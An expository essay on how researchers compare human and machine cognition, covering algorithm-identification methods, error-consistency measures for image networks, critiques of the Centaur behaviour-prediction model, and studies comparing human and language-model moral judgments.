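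An algorithm doesn't need a perfect score to be a good explanation. Suppose a network adds by carrying digits but always gets a few particular sums wrong. An algorithm that carries digits and also lists these exceptions would match the network better than one that only carries digits. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation and the better guide to new cases. We can call the wrong answers mistakes only if we describe the network by an algorithm that it sometimes fails to follow. The same is true of a child who answers 52 to 27 + 35. If we say she forgot to carry, we are choosing the school method over an odder rule that fits her answers exactly.

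Some researchers would give up the search for one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues, who discuss this view, note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works. Comparing a model with a person requires more. If the model's states fit both the person's algorithm and a rival one, we still don't know whether the model runs the person's algorithm.

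### Comparing two models without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva tried to avoid this difficulty by asking only whether two models share an algorithm. Their method, Congruity, was the source of the scores for the sorting and duplicate-finding networks. It has three steps:

1. Take one model and alter parts of it that play no role in the task. The altered copy should still use the same algorithm.
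2. Measure whether the original's internal representations are closer to those of the copy or to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this with many altered copies, taking each of the two models as the original in turn.

If the two models use the same algorithm, the other model should be no easier to tell from the original than a copy is, so the copy should be closer only about half the time. If they use different algorithms, the copy should nearly always be closer. The score is

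1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each model, and s is the number of comparisons in which the copy was closer. In ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the copy is closer in 10 of them, the score is 1. If it is closer in 15, the score is 0.5, and if it is closer in all 20, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this method to GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the task of choosing the right name. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task. However, two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against particular GPT-2 models, for unexplained reasons. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one that shares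 its algorithm.

The method works without naming the algorithm, but someone must first find the parts of the model that don't matter for the task. A search of this kind found 85 answers in a network with six hidden units. The method also compares representations linearly, so two models that store the same variables in differently curved ways could appear to use different algorithms.

### Which tests work on human brains

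Geiger and colleagues begin their paper by imagining scientists who can record and alter anything in a living brain. Researchers who have a network's weights are nearly in that position. Those who study people can run only some of the tests:

| Test | What it needs | On a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a variable from activity with a linear mapping | Recordings | Possible, but scanners average over many neurons and electrodes reach only a few |
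| Deleting a part | A way to switch off chosen units | Only roughly, by studying injuries or briefly disrupting an area with magnetic pulses |
| Interchange intervention | Setting chosen units to the exact state that another input produced | Not possible |
| Listing every circuit | Running each part of the system on its own | Not possible |
| Congruity | Recordings, and altered copies that keep the same algorithm | Recordings can be compared, but nobody can make the copies |

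Linear mapping is the test that works best on brains, but it shows the least about the algorithm because it also finds information that the system never uses, such as gender in the two-number example above. To check whether a brain uses a piece of information, researchers would have to change that information and nothing else, and no current technique is precise enough to do this in people.

Other people's brains might replace the altered copies that Congruity requires, but the experimenter would first need to know which people use the same algorithm, since two people can add with different ones. Brain scans and network activations also differ in noise and detail, so a network could appear more similar to its altered copy than to any brain, even one that used the same algorithm.

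Swaps are possible when people keep part of their working outside their heads. A child adding 27 and 35 on paper writes down a carried 1. If someone erases it while she looks away and she then answers 52, she was relying on the written 1. If she still answers 62, she had kept the carry in her head or was using another method. Researchers have to test steps that happen entirely in the head less directly. They can identify an algorithm in a network, work out what errors and delays people should show if they used it, and check whether people show them.

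## What shared errors show about humans and machines

Two competent systems will usually both answer a question correctly if it has a right answer, however they work. So if a person and a machine both answer 62 to 27 + 35, we learn almost nothing about their procedures. We learn more if both answer 52, because people get 52 when they add column by column and forget to carry the 1.

### Why a shared mistake counts for more

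The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | same process) / P(observation | different processes).

Suppose a child who carries digits gets sums like this right 95% of the time and forgets the carry the other 5%. A machine might do the same, or it might use a stored table in which 5% of the entries are wrong, with the wrong numbers spread evenly over 100 possibilities. Once the child has answered, we can work out how likely the machine is to give the same answer:

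| Shared answer | Probability if the machine carries | Probability if it uses the table | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| 52 | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

If we had initially thought the table ten times as likely as carrying, a shared wrong answer of 52 would make carrying ten times as likely as the table. A shared correct answer of 62 would not change the odds, and neither would a hundred more shared correct answers.

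The ratio depends on the alternative explanation. Suppose someone compiled the table from children's homework, so that 3% of its entries for such sums contain a forgotten carry. The ratio for a shared 52 then falls from 100 to less than 2, because the table reproduces the mistakes of children who carry, even though looking up an answer involves no carrying. The shared mistake still has a common cause, which is the homework. Sometimes the question itself causes the shared mistake. For example, no system can recognize an animal in a photograph that is almost black.

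### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, written κ, for comparing people with image networks. It counts how often two systems are both right or both wrong, and corrects for how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

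Suppose two systems each get 90% of a set of yes/no items right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the items. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. In a test of 1,000 items, they would both be wrong on 25, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

Without the correction, agreement between accurate systems is high regardless of which items they get wrong. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two systems that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of the items, even if they never make a mistake on the same one. When they share no mistakes, κ is slightly below zero.

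Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. If two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of items on which one would have to copy the other's result and answer independently on the rest. A κ of 0.17 corresponds to copying on about one item in six. When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. For systems that are right on 90% and 60% of the items, it can't exceed 0.29, so a machine may score low partly because it is better at the task than people are. The measure is also noisy, since even with 400 items the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items.

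Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting methods that always return the same list by different steps. But similar errors aren't always necessary. Two children who both carry digits, and who forget a carry only when something distracts them, will make their mistakes on different sums. Their κ will be about zero even though they use the same algorithm. A low κ is therefore evidence against a shared process only if that process tends to fail on the same items each time.

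A high κ is also ambiguous. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's correct answers and people's accuracy on each item, so it measures whether the model tends to get the same items wrong as people do. It ignores which wrong answer each system gives, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a network that mistakes it for a truck count as agreeing. Judging by the likelihood ratio, this discards some of the best evidence, because two systems are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance than to both be wrong by chance.

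### People and image networks

In one of the 2020 comparisons, people and networks sorted 1,280 pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with an elephant's skin, and people saw it for a fifth of a second. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. One of the networks, CORnet-S, had brain-inspired feedback connections and a leading score on Brain-Score. Another, ResNet-50, was a standard network without feedback connections.

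| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The network designed to resemble the brain got almost the same pictures wrong as the ordinary network did, but its mistakes overlapped with people's barely more than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

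Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger comparison of 52 networks and found that many of them differed greatly from people in accuracy, which by itself lowers κ. When they added confidence intervals, they found that people still agreed with one another more than with the networks, but many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance, which makes the networks harder to rank.

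Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the same human data but grouped the distorted pictures by how hard people found them. They also measured how often two systems that were both wrong chose the same wrong label. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistently similar to people across levels of difficulty. Some models came close to people in their choice of wrong labels on moderately difficult pictures. Overall, though, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

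The newest commercial models complicate this conclusion. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to recognize. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Most of these made errors that were less similar to a person's than another person's would be, but four, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with the human group, above the average of 0.489 between two people. Matching a group could be easier than matching one person, so Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine. The average was nearly the same, 0.487.

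The eighty silhouettes show that a machine can be more accurate than people and still have trouble with the same pictures, but they are too few to show that these models resemble people more than people resemble one another. The shared errors weaken any general claim that machines don't err as people do. They are only modest evidence of a shared process, because some outlines are ambiguous for any system that has nothing but the outline.

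People's and networks' judgments about videos still differ clearly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, asked both to predict whether two objects would touch in 1,200 clips that stopped before the end. The best network, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. Yet the network's majority answer, taken over eight versions, differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the clips. When the researchers split about 100 people into two halves, the halves' majorities differed on only 4.8%.

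These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The majority answer of 50 people hides individual slips, so two individuals would agree less often than two halves of the group. Li and colleagues also report a κ of 0.48 between the network and people, but they calculate it from the answers rather than from whether the answers were right, so part of it comes from both sides often being right. If both majorities were right on about 74% of the clips, the κ for errors would be closer to 0.3.

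The results for each type of scene are more informative than the overall figure. People did better than the network with falling dominoes (68.7% to 58.2%) and with rolling and sliding objects. The network did better on scenes in which objects might link together (75.6% to 63.8%). Li and colleagues suggest that people run the events forward in their minds, while the network relies more on regularities in how the scene looks. Their analysis is correlational, so it is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

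### Mistakes learned from the same text

Language models share some well-known human mistakes. Here are two arguments of the same form:

- All dogs are mammals, and some mammals are pets, so some dogs are pets.
- All dogs are mammals, and some mammals are cats, so some dogs are cats.

Neither argument is valid, but the one about pets is more tempting to accept because its conclusion is true. People are more likely to judge an argument valid if they agree with its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, and Ku and colleagues report that language models show it too.

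GPT-4's probability estimates, which break the rules of probability much as people's do, are another example. One of these rules is that for any two events, the following sum should be zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

Adding the probabilities of two events, then subtracting the probability that both happen and the probability that at least one does, should give 0. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5, wind 0.4, both together 0.3 and at least one of them 0.5 gets 0.1 instead. Ku and colleagues add that when researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, both GPT-4's answers and people's varied most for events with mid-range probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1.

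This last pattern is very weak evidence that people judge a probability by calling a few cases to mind and counting. Counting would produce the pattern. With ten cases each time, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.16 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 for a probability of 0.1. But many other noisy processes would produce a similar pattern, because answers on a scale from 0 to 1 can't vary much if their average is close to either end.

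Content effects raise a different problem, because people wrote the text that language models learn from. If that text contains many bad arguments with true conclusions, presented as good ones, a system that learned to continue it could acquire the bias without reasoning as people do, like the table compiled from homework. GPT-4 has more trouble counting 29 letters than 30, which is better evidence about the process behind its answers because people have no reason to make that mistake.

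Separately built machines can make very similar mistakes. In the 2020 study, the most similar pair of networks had a κ of 0.793 on one set of pictures, more than two people typically reach. One network had 121 layers and the other 18, and their layers were connected differently, but both were trained on the same collection of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that combining the answers of such networks will help less than one might hope, since they tend to get the same pictures wrong. The networks also shared broad design features, so the training photographs may not be the only cause.

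The same concern applies to language models that learn from overlapping collections of text. Klein and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and colleagues. *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* proposes a version of κ for language models that compares which answers they choose, not only whether they are right. On a question with four options, two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. If they agree much more often than that, they may share a way of reasoning, or they may have read the same false statement. A person who had read that statement might give the same answer.

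New questions can help separate these explanations. An experimenter could teach people and a model some facts about an invented country, then ask both to judge arguments about it. A model that had only memorized people's verdicts on familiar arguments would have no verdicts to repeat. If its new beliefs still biased its judgments, the bias would have to come from something more general, though the model could also have learned that from human writing.

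### What Centaur learned to predict

The problem of shared data is especially clear with Centaur, because its developers trained this language model to match people's choices in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who presented it in *Nature* in 2025, converted 160 experiments into text. The collection, Psych-101, covers 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. Each transcript contains one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose.

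The developers started from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had released. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights to predict each choice from the preceding text. They scored each prediction by the surprisal of the person's actual choice, which is low if the model gave that choice a high probability.

The developers then tested Centaur on people whose sessions they had kept out of its training. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, Centaur predicted these people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also predicted choices when a task's cover story featured flying carpets instead of spaceships, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two. It even did well on logical reasoning, which its training had not included.

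The altered tasks suggest that Centaur learned regularities in how people choose, rather than only memorizing old answers. Untuned language models can get these regularities wrong. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, the predicted choices were much more rational than the ones people actually make.

But Centaur's success is weak evidence that it works as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistaken inference the ascription fallacy. A researcher finds that a machine performs like people, then explains its performance with the theory that explains human performance. Training rewarded Centaur for agreeing with people, whatever process it used, so we should expect close agreement even if the process isn't human.

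Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with other language models on the two-step task, in which people make a choice, move to one of two situations and choose again for a reward. The other models had no special training on the task but could look up a description of it. They fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. A good fit on this task therefore can't identify a process that only people and Centaur share. But this was only one task, and the result doesn't show that Centaur's process differs from people's.

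The developers also compared Centaur's internal states with brain scans, including scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. When they pooled all the layers, Centaur's states predicted activity in the readers' language areas slightly better than the original Llama's did, but the improvement wasn't significant in any single layer. They wanted to check that training on choices hadn't damaged the model's match with the brain, and the result supports the view that it hadn't. The result is little evidence of how people make choices, since the participants were only reading.

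### Running Centaur on its own

Centaur uses a person's earlier choices to predict their next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model of behaviour should also produce human-like choices when the earlier choices it is given are its own.

A simple rule can predict a person's choices well without being able to learn as the person does. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The machine on the left pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and then the machines swap. The person chooses left for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses right for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it will choose the same machine in every round. It predicts well because the person's previous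 choices already reflect what the person has learned.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in three tasks:

- In a slot-machine task like this one, Centaur switched only weakly after the change. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly.
- In the horizon task, people explore less familiar options more if they have six choices left than if they have one. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices well, but on its own it didn't show the effect.
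- In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, people have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

The first comparison is less direct than the others because its reference choices came from a standard model of learning instead of people. The horizon task provides the strongest evidence. Psychologists designed it to reveal how people balance exploration against reward, and Centaur predicted people's choices without reproducing the way they make this trade-off.

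Other critics argue in *A model without a theory* that Centaur isn't bound by even basic constraints on human thought, and that it therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. One might expect this from differences in memory. Most people can repeat back only about seven digits, because they have to hold them in mind. A language model has the whole list in its input, and nothing in its design makes it lose the eighth digit. It might learn to imitate forgetting from transcripts of people who forgot, but it would be copying the result of a limit it doesn't have. The earlier finding that Centaur often predicts people's choices without the proper task instructions also supports the critics' objection.

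*A model without a theory* also objects that Centaur hasn't faced severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it worked differently from people. The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea. A few hundred choices from an experiment where two hypotheses make opposite predictions may distinguish them better than ten million ordinary choices.

### From prediction to theory

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They note that its developers called it the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 preprint, but toned this down for publication. In the published article, the developers say that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory.

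The best answer Centaur's developers give to the criticism that prediction explains nothing is an example of how to use prediction. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The developers gave the data to a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The developers turned this into a formal model and compared it with Centaur, using a score where lower is better.

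| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Suggested rule | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Revised rule | 71.7 |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the suggested rule did, which showed that the rule had missed something predictable. So the developers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule hadn't. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule matched Centaur's score by combining the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, instead of using one only to break ties in the other.

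In this example, Centaur only provides an estimate of how well anyone could predict the choices, so its own process doesn't matter. The theory is the revised rule, which a psychologist can read and test. Another rule might fit the same choices, so the revised rule still needs evidence that it describes the process behind them. Response times could help decide between the two rules, as could new products for which they predict different choices.

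The dispute over how general Centaur is has continued in 2026. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes every Centaur experiment as a string of tokens that begins with instructions and grows as the model adds its outputs. On this description, a memory test and a gambling task are the same task for Centaur, which is to continue a text. The developers could reply that Centaur is general in the sense they care about, because it predicts people's behaviour in so many kinds of experiment. These views can both be accurate, since a single procedure can cover a wide range of behaviour.

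### Competence and performance

A mismatch between human and machine answers can mislead, just as a match can. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to carry digits may still answer 52 when distracted by a ringing phone. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a difference in performance between people and machines reveals a difference in competence only if the test puts both under comparable constraints.

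Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a large effect of this kind in the standard comparison of people and image networks. People see each picture for only a fifth of a second, and at that speed the eye and the early stages of vision lose much of the fine detail. The network gets every pixel. When the researchers blurred the pictures before giving them to a network, its errors became much more human:

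| Measure | Network, sharp pictures | Network, blurred pictures | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ with people | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Choices by shape rather than texture | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% | 72% |

The network's weights were the same throughout, so more than half of the original gap in κ came from the pictures the network received, not from how it processed them. Some of the improvement may come from the drop in accuracy to the human level, since systems with equal accuracy can reach a higher κ. The researchers also chose the amount of blur that worked best, but a filter based on separate measurements of human vision did almost as well, with a κ of 0.365, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result.

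The change in the use of shape is relevant to the evidence from Bowers and colleagues that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. This network could use shape all along, but often didn't when the pictures were sharp. People go by shape even when they can see the texture clearly, so the network still differs from them in which information it tends to use. If it were tested only with sharp pictures, the results could easily be mistaken for evidence that it can't recognize shapes.

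A fair comparison also requires pictures of suitable difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that when a distortion was so strong that people could only guess, their errors hardly agreed with one another's either. A network's failure to match people on such pictures is not evidence about its strategy. Very easy pictures are also unsuitable because the few mistakes people make on them may be lapses of attention.

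Unequal conditions can favour a machine too. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each person separately, using some of that person's choices to predict the rest. In the tests with Centaur, the cognitive models had to predict the choices of people they had never been fitted to. This could explain part of Centaur's advantage, but not why it did well on altered tasks.

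The video comparison similarly leaves open whether the mistakes come from V-JEPA2 itself. Li and colleagues showed the network about as much of each clip as people saw. But V-JEPA2 doesn't answer questions on its own, so they trained a separate component to read an answer from its internal states, using about 8,000 clips with known outcomes. The mistakes therefore depend on both the network and this component. V-JEPA2 might represent how the dominoes will fall while the component relies on other information that is easier to read. If so, the same network with a different component could make mistakes more like people's.

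## Moral judgments that agree and the reasons behind them

A shared wrong answer to a sum is good evidence of a shared procedure, because everyone agrees that the answer is wrong. Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so if a person and a language model both condemn reading a friend's diary, researchers can't classify the shared verdict as right or wrong. They can still check how the two verdicts change when the case changes, and ask for reasons.

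Two people may also reach the same moral verdict in different ways. Psychologists disagree about what those ways are, so it isn't obvious which human process a model would have to share.

### Two explanations of the trolley verdicts

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, she can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked several thousand people about such cases. About 85% thought turning the trolley was permissible, but only 12% thought pushing the man was, although each act kills one person and saves five.

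John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, explains these verdicts by an unconscious moral grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge actions in a similar way. Like Marr, he starts with what the mind computes, which is a mapping from a description of events to a verdict such as "permissible" or "forbidden". On his account, the mind does the following:

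1. It works out what happened in what order, and what caused what.
2. It identifies which effects were good or bad for someone.
3. It sorts these effects into goals, means and side effects.
4. It applies rules to the result. One rule forbids harming someone as a means, while another allows harm as a side effect if the good achieved is large enough.

The man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. Hauser and colleagues also used a pair of cases in which the side track loops back towards the five. In one, the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man on the loop. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. The bystander does the same thing and one man dies in both cases, but 56% approved when the man was the means and 72% when his death was a side effect, a difference in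 the direction Mikhail's rules predict.

The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the verdicts to two competing processes. The thought of pushing someone triggers a quick emotional response against it, while a slower process counts the lives. Turning a switch barely triggers the emotional response, so the count decides the verdict. In 2001, Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain areas linked to emotion when people considered harming someone at close quarters. People who approved of such harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. McGuire and colleagues showed in 2009 that this delay came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the harm. Other evidence has held up better. People with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion approve of pushing the man more often than other people do.

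Greene's team later asked people about dropping the man through a trapdoor with a remote switch. About six in ten approved, compared with about three in ten for pushing him by hand. Both acts use him as a means, so the rule against using people as means doesn't explain the difference.

Both theories therefore predict the two standard verdicts, and each has difficulty with a case that the other explains more easily. They may also be less opposed than they seem. If the emotional response is stronger when someone is used as a means, it could be part of how the brain applies something close to Mikhail's rules. His theory would then describe roughly what people compute, and Greene's would describe the algorithm they use to compute it.

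### One goal and several mechanisms

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose a third theory in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is the moral view that people should act in ways that everyone affected could agree to. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and effort. Levine and colleagues cite Marr and begin with the function of morality, which they take to be helping people with different interests find arrangements that benefit them all.

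They use a standard result from bargaining theory to show how this differs from maximizing total welfare. Two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first and $2 to the second. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. The Nash bargaining solution is the division with the largest product of the two people's gains.

| Tokens (first person, second person) | Gains | Sum | Product |
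|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10 | $0, $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 3, 7 | $3, $14 | $17 | 42 |
| 5, 5 | $5, $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7, 3 | $7, $6 | $13 | 42 |

The sum is largest when the second person gets everything, but the first person has no reason to agree to that. The product is largest when they split the tokens equally, which most people would probably call fair.

Real negotiation takes time, and the other person may be absent. Levine and colleagues think people therefore use cheaper methods that usually lead to about the same result. Suppose you are hungry, and a colleague who is out of the office keeps granola bars in her desk. You could decide whether to take her last one in several ways:

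- You could apply a rule, such as "don't take other people's food".
- You could weigh outcomes, comparing what the bar is worth to you with what it is worth to her.
- You could imagine asking her, which Levine and colleagues call virtual bargaining.
- You could ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which they call universalization.

If she was saving the bar for a long shift and you can easily buy lunch, all four methods forbid taking it. But if you have diabetes and your blood sugar is falling dangerously, the rule still forbids taking it, while the other three methods probably allow it. These methods are different algorithms because they use different information and take different amounts of effort. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) classes universalization as slow, deliberate thinking for this reason. The same person can condemn an act by applying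 a rule one day and by imagining a negotiation another day.

If this is right, a single mind has several mechanisms for the same function, so a model can't match "the" human process of moral judgment. Researchers would need to know which mechanism people use in a given case. The theory predicts that people make more effort when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people relied less on a general rule as the stakes rose. The evidence for the language models they tested was mixed.

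The best evidence for virtual bargaining is an experiment in which participants judged whether someone could paint a neighbour's house blue to earn a large sum when the neighbour couldn't be reached. Participants tended to find this acceptable if the neighbour would have agreed to it for the share of the money they received. A flat rule against altering other people's property would forbid the painting whatever the share. If participants were simply adding up the benefits, their judgments would depend mainly on the size of the payment, not on who received it.

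In many other cases, people's judgments fit more than one possible goal. Greene and others had already argued that moral rules are low-effort approximations to maximizing welfare. *What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, compares contractualism with other possible functions of morality, including a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. If people use shortcuts, a judgment that fits one goal imperfectly may fit another just as well, which is a version of Love's complaint about rational analysis. Levine and colleagues partly answer this with cases like the blue house, where agreement and total welfare lead to different verdicts.

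They also accept that their theory doesn't cover every moral judgment. Some people condemn acts that harm nobody, and many object when a desperate worker accepts terrible conditions, even if both sides gain from the deal. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that they still understate how many judgments the theory leaves out, since people also have moral views about animals and future generations. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) adds that people's choice among these processes depends on more than how much computation they have available.

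### The same verdicts with different principles

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked whether people and language models give similar reasons when they reach similar verdicts. They selected 500 items from the existing ETHICS collection, with 100 each on everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, judged the same items, and each matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of them.

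For the first three kinds of item, the people and models also chose the reasons for their judgments from a fixed list. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they could select any of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and promises, the overlap is 1/3.

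| What they selected | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday cases (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles for duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Grounds in justice cases (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The overlap of 0.350 between a model and a person is better compared with the overlap of 0.420 between two people than with the 88% agreement on verdicts. Across the four rows, a model matches a person 83% to 89% as well as another person does. The last column also includes four smaller open models, so it doesn't show how closely the three leading models match people. The leading models resemble one another much more than people resemble one another, as image networks trained on the same photographs did in the tests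 of error consistency.

The gap is modest, but the models differ from people in consistent ways, so it isn't only random variation. For everyday cases, respect made up 25.7% of the principles the leading models selected, compared with 18.4% for people, who more often cited honesty and promises. The largest difference was over excuses, which people most often called irrelevant to the duty and the models most often called morally wrong.

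In one item, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and answers no, because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't cancel the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models responded to the theft and not to how the excuse related to the duty to pay.

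Another of their examples counts against this reading. Someone who is due to walk the dog says they don't need to because they walked him yesterday. This excuse is also irrelevant, but it involves nothing like theft. Several models still rejected it and marked it as morally wrong. The models may have detected that the excuse was irrelevant and used "morally wrong" as a general label for bad excuses. Machidon and colleagues stress that they measured the grounds people and models state, which may not be what caused the verdicts. Their human sample was small, consisting of five annotators with a broadly Central European background.

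The reasons a model gives also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which human experts had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against these lists when they discussed the dilemmas freely. When asked to write such lists themselves, they covered between 84% and 89% of the experts' points. So a model that leaves a principle out of its answer may still be able to name it. However, Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, rose from 54% to 86% when the task changed in the same way, almost level with the leading models. Listing considerations may therefore be too easy a task to distinguish good moral reasoning from poor, and it doesn't show which considerations affect a model's verdicts.

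### Thirty scenarios with altered wording

Changing a case shows more directly which features affect a verdict. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words or letters in each to change its meaning. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him".

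Schröder and colleagues asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Centaur, the version of Llama trained on psychology experiments. They told both the people and the models that odd wordings weren't errors.

| Scenario | People, original | People, altered | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, altered |
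|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (altered: rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (altered: shave) him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut (altered: running) on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.80 | −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (altered: rats) | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

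On the original scenarios, each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama and 0.61 for Centaur. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points between versions, compared with 1.25 for Centaur and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama's ratings moved by 1.18 points, almost as much as Centaur's, so Centaur's extra training on human choices made little difference.

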